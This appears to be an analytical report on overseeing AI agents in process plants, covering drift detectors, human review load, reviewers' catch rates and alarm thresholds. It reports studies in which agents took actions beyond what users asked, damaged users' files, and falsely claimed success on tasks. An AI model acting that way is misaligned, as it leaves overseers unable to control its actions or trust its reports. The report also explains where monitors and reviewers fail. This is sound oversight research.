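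The collapse may not apply to current industrial agents. The models tested were small or old, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test the newer Gemma 4 31B. The tasks were artificial and had exact answers, unlike many plant decisions. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data on stability and agreement, and the study didn't test semantic entropy. The formula doesn't depend on the model, but it assumes independent outcomes. Related outcomes would usually make the smallest detectable drop larger.

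### Two proposed alarm rules

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index for systems of several language-model agents. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the baseline. The measures are divided into four groups of three. The index averages the measures in each group, then adds the averages using a weight for each group.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
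|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similar outputs, similar reasoning, confidence calibration |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, parameter values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, efficient handovers, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, human intervention |

The index triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 150 interactions, or about 18 hours of the example agent's decisions.

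The weights could hide a serious fault. Human intervention has a weight of one third of 0.20, so if it fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the index would still be 0.93. If all three measures of tool use fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. Şenol's results are another reason for caution, because an agent can become more consistent as it becomes less accurate. An owner who uses the index should also set a separate threshold for each important measure.

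Rath tested the index only on 847 simulated workflows, although the paper's limitations section reads as if they came from real financial companies. The reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% therefore isn't evidence that working agents drift this much. The baseline of 20 interactions is also very short. At a 4% reversal rate, it would contain fewer than one reversal on average.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, set a separate threshold for each agent by resampling its own record. Their framework is for banks, and it monitors changes in an agent's written reasoning. Software turns each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, a vector, and averages the vectors from approved runs. The drift measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this average and the average of the latest 100 runs. It is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. The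 threshold comes from four steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the approved runs, as large as the original baseline, and average it. The same run may appear more than once.
2. Draw a second sample of 100 from the same runs and average that.
3. Calculate the drift between the two averages. Any drift here is due to chance.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of results exceeds it.

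Both samples must match the sizes used in operation. For an agent with 500 approved runs, splitting the baseline into halves of 250 underestimates the chance variation in a window of 100. In the simulation, this mistake caused false alarms for about 90% of sound agents in the highest risk tier.

| Risk tier | Permitted false-alarm rate per check | Time to resolve a lesser alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 5% | 2 days |
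| 2 | 1% | 5 days |
| 3 (lowest) | 10% | 14 days |

When drift is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a reviewer examines a sample of the agent's reasoning in case the agent has found a new but correct approach. Larger drift or an overdue review suspends the agent. The false-alarm rates are hard to justify for a plant, because the least risky agents would cause twice as many false alarms as the most risky ones.

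This test was also simulated, using artificial vectors for 17 invented agents and no language model. The thresholds separated all ten unchanged agents from the seven with drift, but the drift was large, at least 3.3 times the threshold. The result supports the resampling method but doesn't show how soon it would detect a gradual change in a real agent.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also require the agent to be suspended when the vendor updates its model, until the agent has passed its tests again and has a new baseline. They detect updates by checking the version that the vendor reports, so they would miss an unannounced change under the same version name.

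### Measuring delay in live plants

None of these studies measured how long a detector takes to catch a fault in a working industrial agent. Live trials could establish this if they compared detectors at the same false-alarm rate, such as one per agent per month.

Researchers running the trials would also need to know when each fault began. Maintenance records can show when a sensor failed, and engineers can stage other faults on a copy of the agent that receives live data but can't act. For each kind of drift, the researchers would report the median delay between the start of the fault and the alarm, the number of decisions the agent made before the alarm, and the share of faults that no detector caught. The delay should include any time spent waiting for outcomes.

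Checking the false-alarm rate also takes time. Three fault-free months without an alarm would give 95% confidence that one agent's rate is below one a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a year, ten agents would each need to run for almost four months without a false alarm.

The trials should record when each fault first pushed the process near a plant limit. If detectors usually alarmed before then, owners would have good reason to act on departures from the normal record without waiting for a limit to trip. If the limits usually tripped first, the detectors would be more useful for finding the cause afterwards and for catching faults that never approach a limit.

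## How many reviews can people handle, and do they catch errors?

Review schemes based on stakes depend on the human reviewer to add protection. The catalyst example relied on a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten. Critics argue that people who get frequent requests stop examining them, so approval becomes a formality.

In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Tidwell, who directs threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that nobody can audit an agent that processes thousands of data points a second. Tidwell says reviewers of such an agent only serve as a rubber stamp and should audit its rules instead. The article gives no data, and an agent that makes 200 adjustments a day is far slower than the one Tidwell describes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more gradual problem, oversight saturation, in which repeated requests tire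 reviewers until they approve by reflex. Saturation can begin long before a serious error gets through.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

Industrial alarms are the best-documented precedent. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running too long, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

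The main guide to alarm systems is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Emerson gives typical targets for these systems, based largely on that guide.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Level that requires action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |

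IChemE describes an alarm flood as a rate of alarms that an operator can't manage effectively, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Milford Haven averaged 250 alarms per ten minutes over those eleven minutes.

The fourth and current edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, is the International Society of Automation (ISA)'s *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). Intertek's catalogue lists it as current, but the ANSI web store has marked it as historical. ISA has started work on a revision but doesn't list a newer edition among its recent publications. According to PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, ISA-18.2 is aligned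 with EEMUA 191, so plants that follow either one probably work to similar limits.

### Why a review takes longer than an alarm

Engineers decide in advance what an operator should do about an alarm. For example, a high-level alarm on a tank might require the operator to close the inlet valve. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have time to carry out the defined response before the situation escalates.

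An agent's proposal has no defined response. The reviewer has to work out what the agent wants to do, compare it with the state of the plant, and consider what could go wrong and whether another action would be better. If each review takes six minutes, two requests every ten minutes would create 12 minutes of work in every ten. That rate is within the target for alarms, so a plant can't use alarm targets as review targets.

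HSE also limits how much protection a company can claim from an operator's response. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary alarm of this kind can count for a risk reduction of up to 10 against a major accident. If a company claims more, the alarm and the operator's response have to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, which also covers automatic shutdowns. For a reviewer, the equivalent figure is:

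> risk reduction = 1 / (1 − share of errors caught)

A tenfold reduction therefore requires a reviewer who catches 90% of errors.

### Review time for one agent and for several

The daily workload from one agent is:

> review time = decisions per day × escalation rate × time per review

If the example agent makes 200 decisions a day and sends 10% of them for human review, and each review takes six minutes, the reviews take two hours a day. An owner with four such agents would spend a full eight-hour working day on reviews.

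The owner couldn't do all these reviews promptly in any case. The agent works around the clock, so only about seven of its 20 daily requests arrive during the owner's eight-hour workday. The rest have to wait until morning or go to the operators on shift.

Suppose the plant instead keeps one reviewer on duty at all hours, with no other work. The waits in the table assume that requests arrive at random and that every review takes exactly six minutes.

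| Agents | Reviews per day | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8% | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 120 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 220 | 92% | 33 minutes |
| 12 | 240 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Adding an eleventh agent more than doubles the wait. Real requests would also cluster, as alarms do. If a cooling-water failure made ten agents each send four requests in an hour, the reviewer would have four hours of work in that hour. The plant would have to cut the escalation rate to 1% to keep total review time for ten agents to two hours a day.

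An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target. If each system made 200 decisions a day and each review took six minutes, that would be 7.8 hours of daily review for the first and 5.9 for the second.

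Asking for more reviews can let more errors through. In the earlier example of confidence thresholds, the lower threshold sent 20 adjustments to a person, including five errors, and the higher one sent 80, including seven. If reviewers caught 80% of errors at the lower load but only 40% at the higher one, the number they stopped would fall from four a day to about three.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this pattern in a mathematical model, where escalating every decision is less safe than escalating only some. The researchers say this result follows from the model's assumption that reviewers get worse as their load rises, and they haven't yet tested it on people.

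### How often people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation without looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, link it to a long line of research, including Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how well people supervise AI agents.

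*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the example plant, a reviewer covering ten agents would receive more than 50 requests in every eight-hour shift.

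In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but this is weaker evidence than the experiment because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to replace most of these approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an operator responsible for a reactor.

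Human review worked better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far, letting through 96 of 238.

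Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 Python programmers each do six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

| Study | Errors among the items reviewed | Share caught | Equivalent risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command per session | 13.6% | 1.2 |
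| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two hidden defects in six tasks | 39% | 1.7 |
| Yan, separate approvals | Seven of 18 actions | 60% | 2.5 |

In all three studies, review added some protection, but far less than a factor of ten. Reviewers caught a larger share of errors where errors were more common. This could be a coincidence, since the tasks differed in many other ways, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare faults. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as agents improve.

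Defenders of the stakes view can answer that they want people to review only a few important actions. Anthropic's data give them some support, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than errors, though. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its automated check also brings the user back in after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, a rare example of a published numerical trigger.

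Reviewing three catalyst doses a day would take only 18 minutes, but a low workload doesn't solve the problem of rare errors. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong, the whole plant would see a wrong dose about once every 11 months, and an individual operator might go years without seeing one.

Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions either. In another group in Yan's study, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but participants blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests made people less careful.

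### What reviewers see and notice

Reviewers often don't know when they have missed something. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a hidden defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An owner therefore can't measure the quality of reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a plant shouldn't expect one bad incident to keep its reviewers alert for months.

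Programming expertise seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A reactor expert would therefore probably review a catalyst dose better than an expert on the agent.

Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. Joo and Kim's imaginary setpoint changes could mislead an operator in the same way.

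Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A plant that adopts a clearer display should check how many errors its reviewers catch, because speed and reviewer satisfaction don't show that reviews have improved.

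Some approval requests give the reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative; for example, it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A similar request in a plant would give a new valve position but not the temperature it should produce. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent addresses this by explaining complex commands and their side effects in plain language.

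### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times because a low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and short response times may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. All three measures can mislead. A 20-second review may come from an expert or from someone who didn't read the request, and an operator who approves nearly everything may just work the quietest shift.

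On-screen activity is no better as a measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a hidden defect, and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so an owner who judged reviewers by their activity could mistake careful ones for inattentive ones.

The override rate is the hardest to interpret. Suppose people at the example plant review 600 decisions in a month and override 12, or 2%. Two very different situations could produce this rate.

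| | Good agent, attentive reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among the 600 | 15 | 120 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Errors that get through | 3 | 108 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 32 | 4 |

The owner can't see how many real errors there were, but can find out how attentive the reviewers are by planting some errors among the real requests. If planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and every override is justified, then:

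> real errors ≈ overrides / share of planted errors caught

This gives 12/0.8 = 15 errors in the first case and 12/0.1 = 120 in the second. Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with 95% confidence intervals of about 65% to 90% in the first case and 4% to 23% in the second, but that is enough to tell the two cases apart. At six minutes each, the 40 extra reviews would take four hours a month.

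IMDA's list of measures doesn't include planted cases, but the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests something similar. ICO's *Human review* recommends "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. It also tells organisations to log the reason for each override and give reviewers a manageable caseload. The guidance covers decisions that use personal data, but a plant could adopt all three practices.

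To make a planted case, an engineer could take a sound past decision and change one detail, such as which pump a bearing is for. The software must block the planted command even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, only the text of the request changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The plant shouldn't run tests during a process upset, and it should tell the reviewer about each test immediately afterwards, before a false reading or command can affect another decision.

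Some planted cases should be sound but unusual, like the Yokkaichi controller's valve movements. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Planting errors also makes faulty requests more common. In the first case, it would raise their share from 2.5% to 8.6%, which might keep reviewers more alert. If so, the measured catch rate may hold only while the tests continue. For catalyst doses, where an operator might otherwise never see an error, the added alertness could be a good reason to keep testing permanently.

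### Testing review loads in working plants

The 2026 experiments tested programmers, office workers and members of the public, mostly on software tasks. To find out how many reviews plant operators can handle, researchers would have to measure how many errors operators catch at different review loads.

For example, a trial could randomly assign shifts to 10, 20 or 40 reviews and insert one error in every 20 requests. Keeping this share constant would separate the effect of a heavy load from the effect of rare errors. About 80 inserted errors at each load would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. That would take 160 shifts at the lowest load, 80 at the middle one and 40 at the highest, or about three months in total at a plant with three shifts a day. Results from the same few operators would be correlated, so the trial should cover several plants. It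 should also record how often operators reject sound decisions.

If operators still caught 90% of errors at 40 reviews a shift, plants could require approval for many more actions and count on a tenfold reduction in risk. If they caught only 40% even at ten reviews a shift, the critics would be largely right, and a plant would need interlocks or tighter limits on the agent wherever a single error could do serious harm.

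## How should thresholds be set, and who should set them?

The share of errors that reviewers catch also affects which decisions are worth reviewing. A review takes time even when it finds nothing, so the plant has to weigh that time against the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### A cost rule for reviews

Let q be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the cost of a review and e the chance that the review catches an error. Without a review, the expected loss is qL. With one, the plant pays c and still expects to lose (1 − e)qL. Reviewing is cheaper when

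> c + (1 − e)qL < qL

which simplifies to

> q > c/(eL)

Suppose a wrong change to the reactor's temperature ruins a €20,000 batch, and a review costs €40 in operator time and delay. The table applies the rule to a change with a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Review if the chance of error exceeds | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
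| 80% | 0.25% | €100 | €60 |
| 30% | 0.67% | €100 | €110 |

The plant should therefore review fewer decisions when its reviewers perform poorly. The expected loss of €100 would remain, and the plant would have to reduce it in another way, such as by allowing the agent to make only smaller changes.

The threshold also depends on the cost of an error. With good reviewers, it is 50% for a €100 tank error and 0.025% for a €200,000 catalyst error.

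If reviewers catch every error, the rule reduces to Chow's, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove has the lowest cost for a well-calibrated agent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version for reviewers who leave a fixed share r of items wrong, including any errors they introduce. Under this version, review is worthwhile only if q exceeds r + c/L. If 0.5% of reactor changes are still wrong after review, the threshold is 0.7%.

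When every decision of one type is equally likely to be wrong, reviewing all of them or none costs least. The statistician W. Edwards Deming reached the same conclusion about inspecting parts from suppliers, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule. Reviewing only some decisions saves money if a signal, such as a disagreement between sensors, identifies the riskier ones. A plant that reviews none should still check a random sample, because otherwise it wouldn't notice a rise in the error rate.

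An agent told only to "ask when unsure" will apply whatever threshold its model has. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models was equally likely to act or ask. This threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually ask even if they were certain to be right. Model size didn't predict the threshold.

Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than asking can help it decide when to ask. When researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and gave it more time to reason, it chose correctly between acting and asking 87% of the time, up from 65%. But they also told it how accurate its information was in each case, which a plant often can't do. It is safer to enforce the threshold in software outside the agent.

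### When the rule fails

The rule needs a price for every error, and a plant should use hazard analysis, not this rule, to decide how to protect people from injury. The rule also treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing €200 million as equal to a certain loss of €20,000, although only the first could close the company.

Uncertainty about a purely financial loss is easier to handle. If a bad temperature change might cost from €5,000 to €50,000, the threshold with good reviewers is between 1% and 0.1%. An agent that gets 4% of these changes wrong needs review at either figure. If it gets 0.5% wrong, whether it needs review depends on the loss, so the plant should estimate the loss more carefully or review the changes until it does.

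The cost of a review also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a charge for the delay each review causes to other work, which raises the threshold when reviewers are busy. If a review in a busy hour causes €60 of extra delay elsewhere, its total cost is €100 and the reactor threshold rises from 0.25% to 0.63%. Raising the threshold is sensible for routine work but risky during a process upset, when errors may also cost more.

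### Why most alarms are false

Plant operators rarely know how likely a single decision is to be wrong, so they usually rely on a monitor that flags suspicious decisions. If harmful decisions are rare, most of the alarms from even a good monitor will be false.

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful decisions but flags 2% of sound ones. Over 500 days, the example agent would make 100,000 decisions, of which 100 would be harmful and 99,900 sound.

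| Alarm rule | Harmful decisions flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Both of two independent monitors | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Either of two independent monitors | 99 | 3,956 | 2.4% |

With one monitor, reviewers would get about four alarms a day, and only one in 23 would be real. If an alarm required agreement from a second monitor with the same error rates, they would get one alarm every four days, and two in three would be real. However, the pair would miss 19 harmful decisions, compared with ten for one monitor alone. The plant could hold actions that both monitors flag and put those flagged by only one into a queue for sampling.

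The improvement depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If the second monitor repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both used the same faulty sensor, only about 12% of the alarms raised by both would be real. Combining a check of the agent's text with an independent temperature reading is probably better than having two language models read the same log.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors for language-model agents. Between 39% and 58% were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. That share would probably be higher in a working plant, where unsafe behaviour should be much rarer than in test data. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so a stricter cut-off would have removed many of both.

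A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% per task if the monitor makes ten independent checks. At 2% per check, the monitor would interrupt 18% of sound ten-step maintenance tasks.

### Setting a threshold in practice

The plant can start by running the agent without authority to act. The agent proposes adjustments while operators make the real ones, and the control system records both. After 30 days, the example plant would have 6,000 proposals as a baseline. But the process responds only to the operators' settings, so engineers have to judge or simulate what the agent's proposals would have done.

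The same period can show how well the operators perform. *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicines manufacturing from PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Under that rule, an agent with a 4% error rate would pass if operators got 5% of the same adjustments wrong, but fail if they got 2% wrong. The draft also requires a process expert to define the acceptance criteria before testing starts.

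Draft Annex 22 excludes language models from critical uses, so it offers an example of how to set thresholds but does not authorize agents built on those models. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing this exclusion. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still describes the document as a draft.

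Next, the plant fixes a review budget, such as two hours a day, which is enough to review 20 decisions, or 10% of the agent's daily total. The initial threshold is the risk score that 600 of the 6,000 proposals exceed. The score should be the expected loss, qL, rather than the chance of error alone. For example, a reactor change with a 1% chance of a €20,000 error has an expected loss of €200, compared with €10 for a tank adjustment with a 10% chance of a €100 error.

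Setting thresholds for several review-time budgets shows what more review time would achieve. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds the best thresholds for each budget and plots the resulting accuracy against review load. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that returns diminish when the most valuable reviews come first, so a second daily hour of review saves no more than the first.

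The review budget may be too small. If the cost rule requires 45 reviews a day and reviewers can handle only 20, the plant needs more reviewers or an agent with less authority. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* treats a system as unfit to act alone if no threshold satisfies both the error limits and the review capacity. It also rules out relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

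The threshold then needs testing on data that wasn't used to set it. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity, with thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of cases. On new cases, two of the monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Confirming with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5% takes at least 59 independent cases in which nothing was wrong, even if none of them causes an alarm.

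Successful runs alone are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) set a CUSUM alarm this way for an agent that operates a desktop computer. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the actual rate was 6.6%, and the alarm detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. But it detected no failures in media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and wrongly claim success.

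To find such gaps, the plant has to test the monitor on faults. Using a copy of the agent that can't act, it can replay past incidents and inject new faults, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C low or a valve that sticks. If the monitor catches 27 of 30 faults, its true catch rate for faults like these is probably between 73% and 98%.

Finally, the plant should set separate warning and action levels, which can come from control charts. The agent keeps its authority at the warning level and loses some of it at the action level.

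Each level also needs a period over which it applies. AWS recommends defining a target by its indicator, threshold, required success rate, period and error budget, which is the permitted shortfall. For the example reactor, the target might be no more than 30 minutes above 126 °C on at least 90% of days in any 30-day period, which gives an error budget of three days. If the agent let the reactor exceed the 30-minute limit on two days in the first week, an alarm on how fast the budget was being used would alert the owner before it ran out.

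### How much a clean record proves

An agent with no recorded failures can still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence, which is approximately

> 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 10% after 30 trials without a failure, and 1% after 300. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

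For the example reactor, about 1,200 changes without an error are needed to show that the error rate is below the 0.25% threshold. If the agent proposes six changes a day, this takes 200 days. One error raises the requirement to about 1,900 changes.

The trials must also be independent. Fifty adjustments during one humid afternoon are closer to one trial than to 50. Someone must check each outcome too, because an adjustment that nobody examined isn't evidence of success.

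### Vendors' round numbers

Some vendors offer thresholds without this work. *How to Build Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Production AI Agents* (Wells, 2025) recommends escalating 10% to 15% of decisions and asking for review when confidence is below 80% to 90%. The article comes from Galileo, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. It calls the escalation target sustainable but gives no derivation or source for it.

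Whether an escalation rate of 10% to 15% is sustainable depends on the number of agents and reviewers. For one example agent, it means two to three hours of review a day. Ten such agents at 15% would require 30 hours a day, which is more than one reviewer can do. Wells also treats a 60% escalation rate as a sign of miscalibration. However, in the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the safest rates were between 64% and 72% because the researchers had chosen mostly difficult cases.

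The cost rule shows when the recommended confidence levels would make sense. If a €40 review catches 80% of errors, an 80% cut-off is right when an error costs €250 and a 90% cut-off when it costs €500, which are plausible figures for a refund or a misplaced order. For a €20,000 batch, the cut-off should be 99.75%. Wells suggests higher cut-offs for finance and healthcare, but even 95% is right only for an error that costs €1,000.

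Other vendors give different figures. For agents that deal with customers, QServices considers an escalation rate above 30% usually too high and one below 2% often too low. DataRobot's *How to measure agent performance* recommends that agents achieve at least 85% of their goals and follow prescribed workflows at least 95% of the time. At the example plant, 95% adherence would allow ten departures from procedure every day.

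Some vendors are more cautious about targets. Fini's *Escalation rate* notes that no standards body publishes one and suggests comparing the rate with the company's own baseline and costs. Alhena's *Your AI Escalates 30% of Conversations* argues for judging whether each escalation was correct. This is better advice for a plant, because an agent can meet a 12% target while escalating the wrong cases.

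### Fixed or adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and audit, but it doesn't adjust when conditions change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that adaptive thresholds could do better by accounting for an action's importance, whether it can be reversed, and the risk that has built up during a task, but it leaves open how to set them.

One reason to adapt thresholds is that a trend can reveal a problem before the level does. tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed* (2026) recommends alerts on the slope of the escalation rate. If the rate rises from 5% to 9% in a week, something has clearly changed, but an alert with a fixed limit of 15% won't trigger.

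A threshold may also stop working when the agent changes. Kumar and colleagues applied their alarm to runs planned by a stronger model, and the false-alarm rate tripled. An owner who kept the old threshold would have spent much of the review budget on runs that had no problems.

The main danger is that a threshold can adapt to a fault, as one based on a moving baseline can. Suppose an alarm sounds when a week's reversal rate is 25% above the average of the previous four weeks. If the rate grows by 3% a week, it is always only about 8% above that average, so it could climb from 4% to 8% in 24 weeks without triggering an alarm. A fixed limit of 6% would trigger one in week 14. An alert based on the rate's slope could also miss this fault, because 3% a week is a gradual increase.

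A reasonable compromise is to let software tighten thresholds automatically but require a person to loosen them. The plant should also keep a fixed outer limit for each important indicator, and safe operating limits should never adapt to the agent's behaviour.

### Who should own the thresholds

Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, argues that operations leaders should set and own escalation thresholds. Suppliers want a system that works for many customers, and IT departments care most about uptime and security. Neither knows what an unnecessary escalation costs on a particular line, or what scrap, downtime or injuries a missed one could cause. IT and the supplier should help implement the thresholds but not choose them.

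The cost rule mostly supports this argument. The loss from an error, the cost of a review and the share of errors that reviewers catch all depend on the plant. A supplier can estimate how often its agent is wrong, but even that rate may change with the plant's equipment.

Panigrahi replaces a single approval gate with three zones.

| Zone | Decisions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Low risk, and similar to many that have gone well | Acts alone |
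| Pause | Moderate risk, or somewhat unfamiliar | Collects more data, records its reasoning and waits briefly for confirmation |
| Escalate | High risk, or very unfamiliar | Waits for a full review |

The pause zone is the weakest part of the scheme because people tend to approve quick confirmation requests without looking when most proposals are sound. For many of these decisions, a second sensor reading or an independent monitor might be a better check, with a person involved only if the result conflicts with the agent's proposal.

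But operations shouldn't have sole control, because a production manager under pressure to meet a target has a reason to choose loose thresholds. In Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, Microsoft's Dayan Rodriguez argues for shared governance among operations, engineering, business and technology staff. The article explains that engineers know when a plausible action would be unsafe, while IT controls access. It also recommends that one named business owner remain responsible.

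These positions are compatible if each threshold has one owner and others can veto changes that affect them. At the example plant, process-safety engineers would set the safe limits, which the agent's owner could tighten but not loosen. The agent's owner would set the other thresholds, and the controls engineer would implement them and report any change to the agent's model. A data analyst would calculate the false-alarm and miss rates, because the agent's owner may lack the statistical training.

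### Graded responses and the return to service

If crossing a threshold can only shut the agent down, the threshold's owner will be tempted to set it too high. IMDA suggests a scheduled review for low-priority alerts, a temporary halt for higher-priority ones, and, for a catastrophic malfunction, termination with a fallback system. In a plant, it helps to add a step between the review and the halt that reduces the agent's authority.

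| Response | When to use it | Evidence needed to restore authority |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An indicator reaches its warning level | None, because the agent keeps its authority |
| Reduced authority | An indicator reaches its action level for one type of action | The cause, a tested repair and enough checked proposals |
| Temporary halt | The agent breaks a safe limit or behaves in a way nobody can explain | The same, plus a period without authority to act |
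| Termination with fallback | Someone has compromised the agent, or it no longer obeys its controls | A full assessment, as for a new agent |

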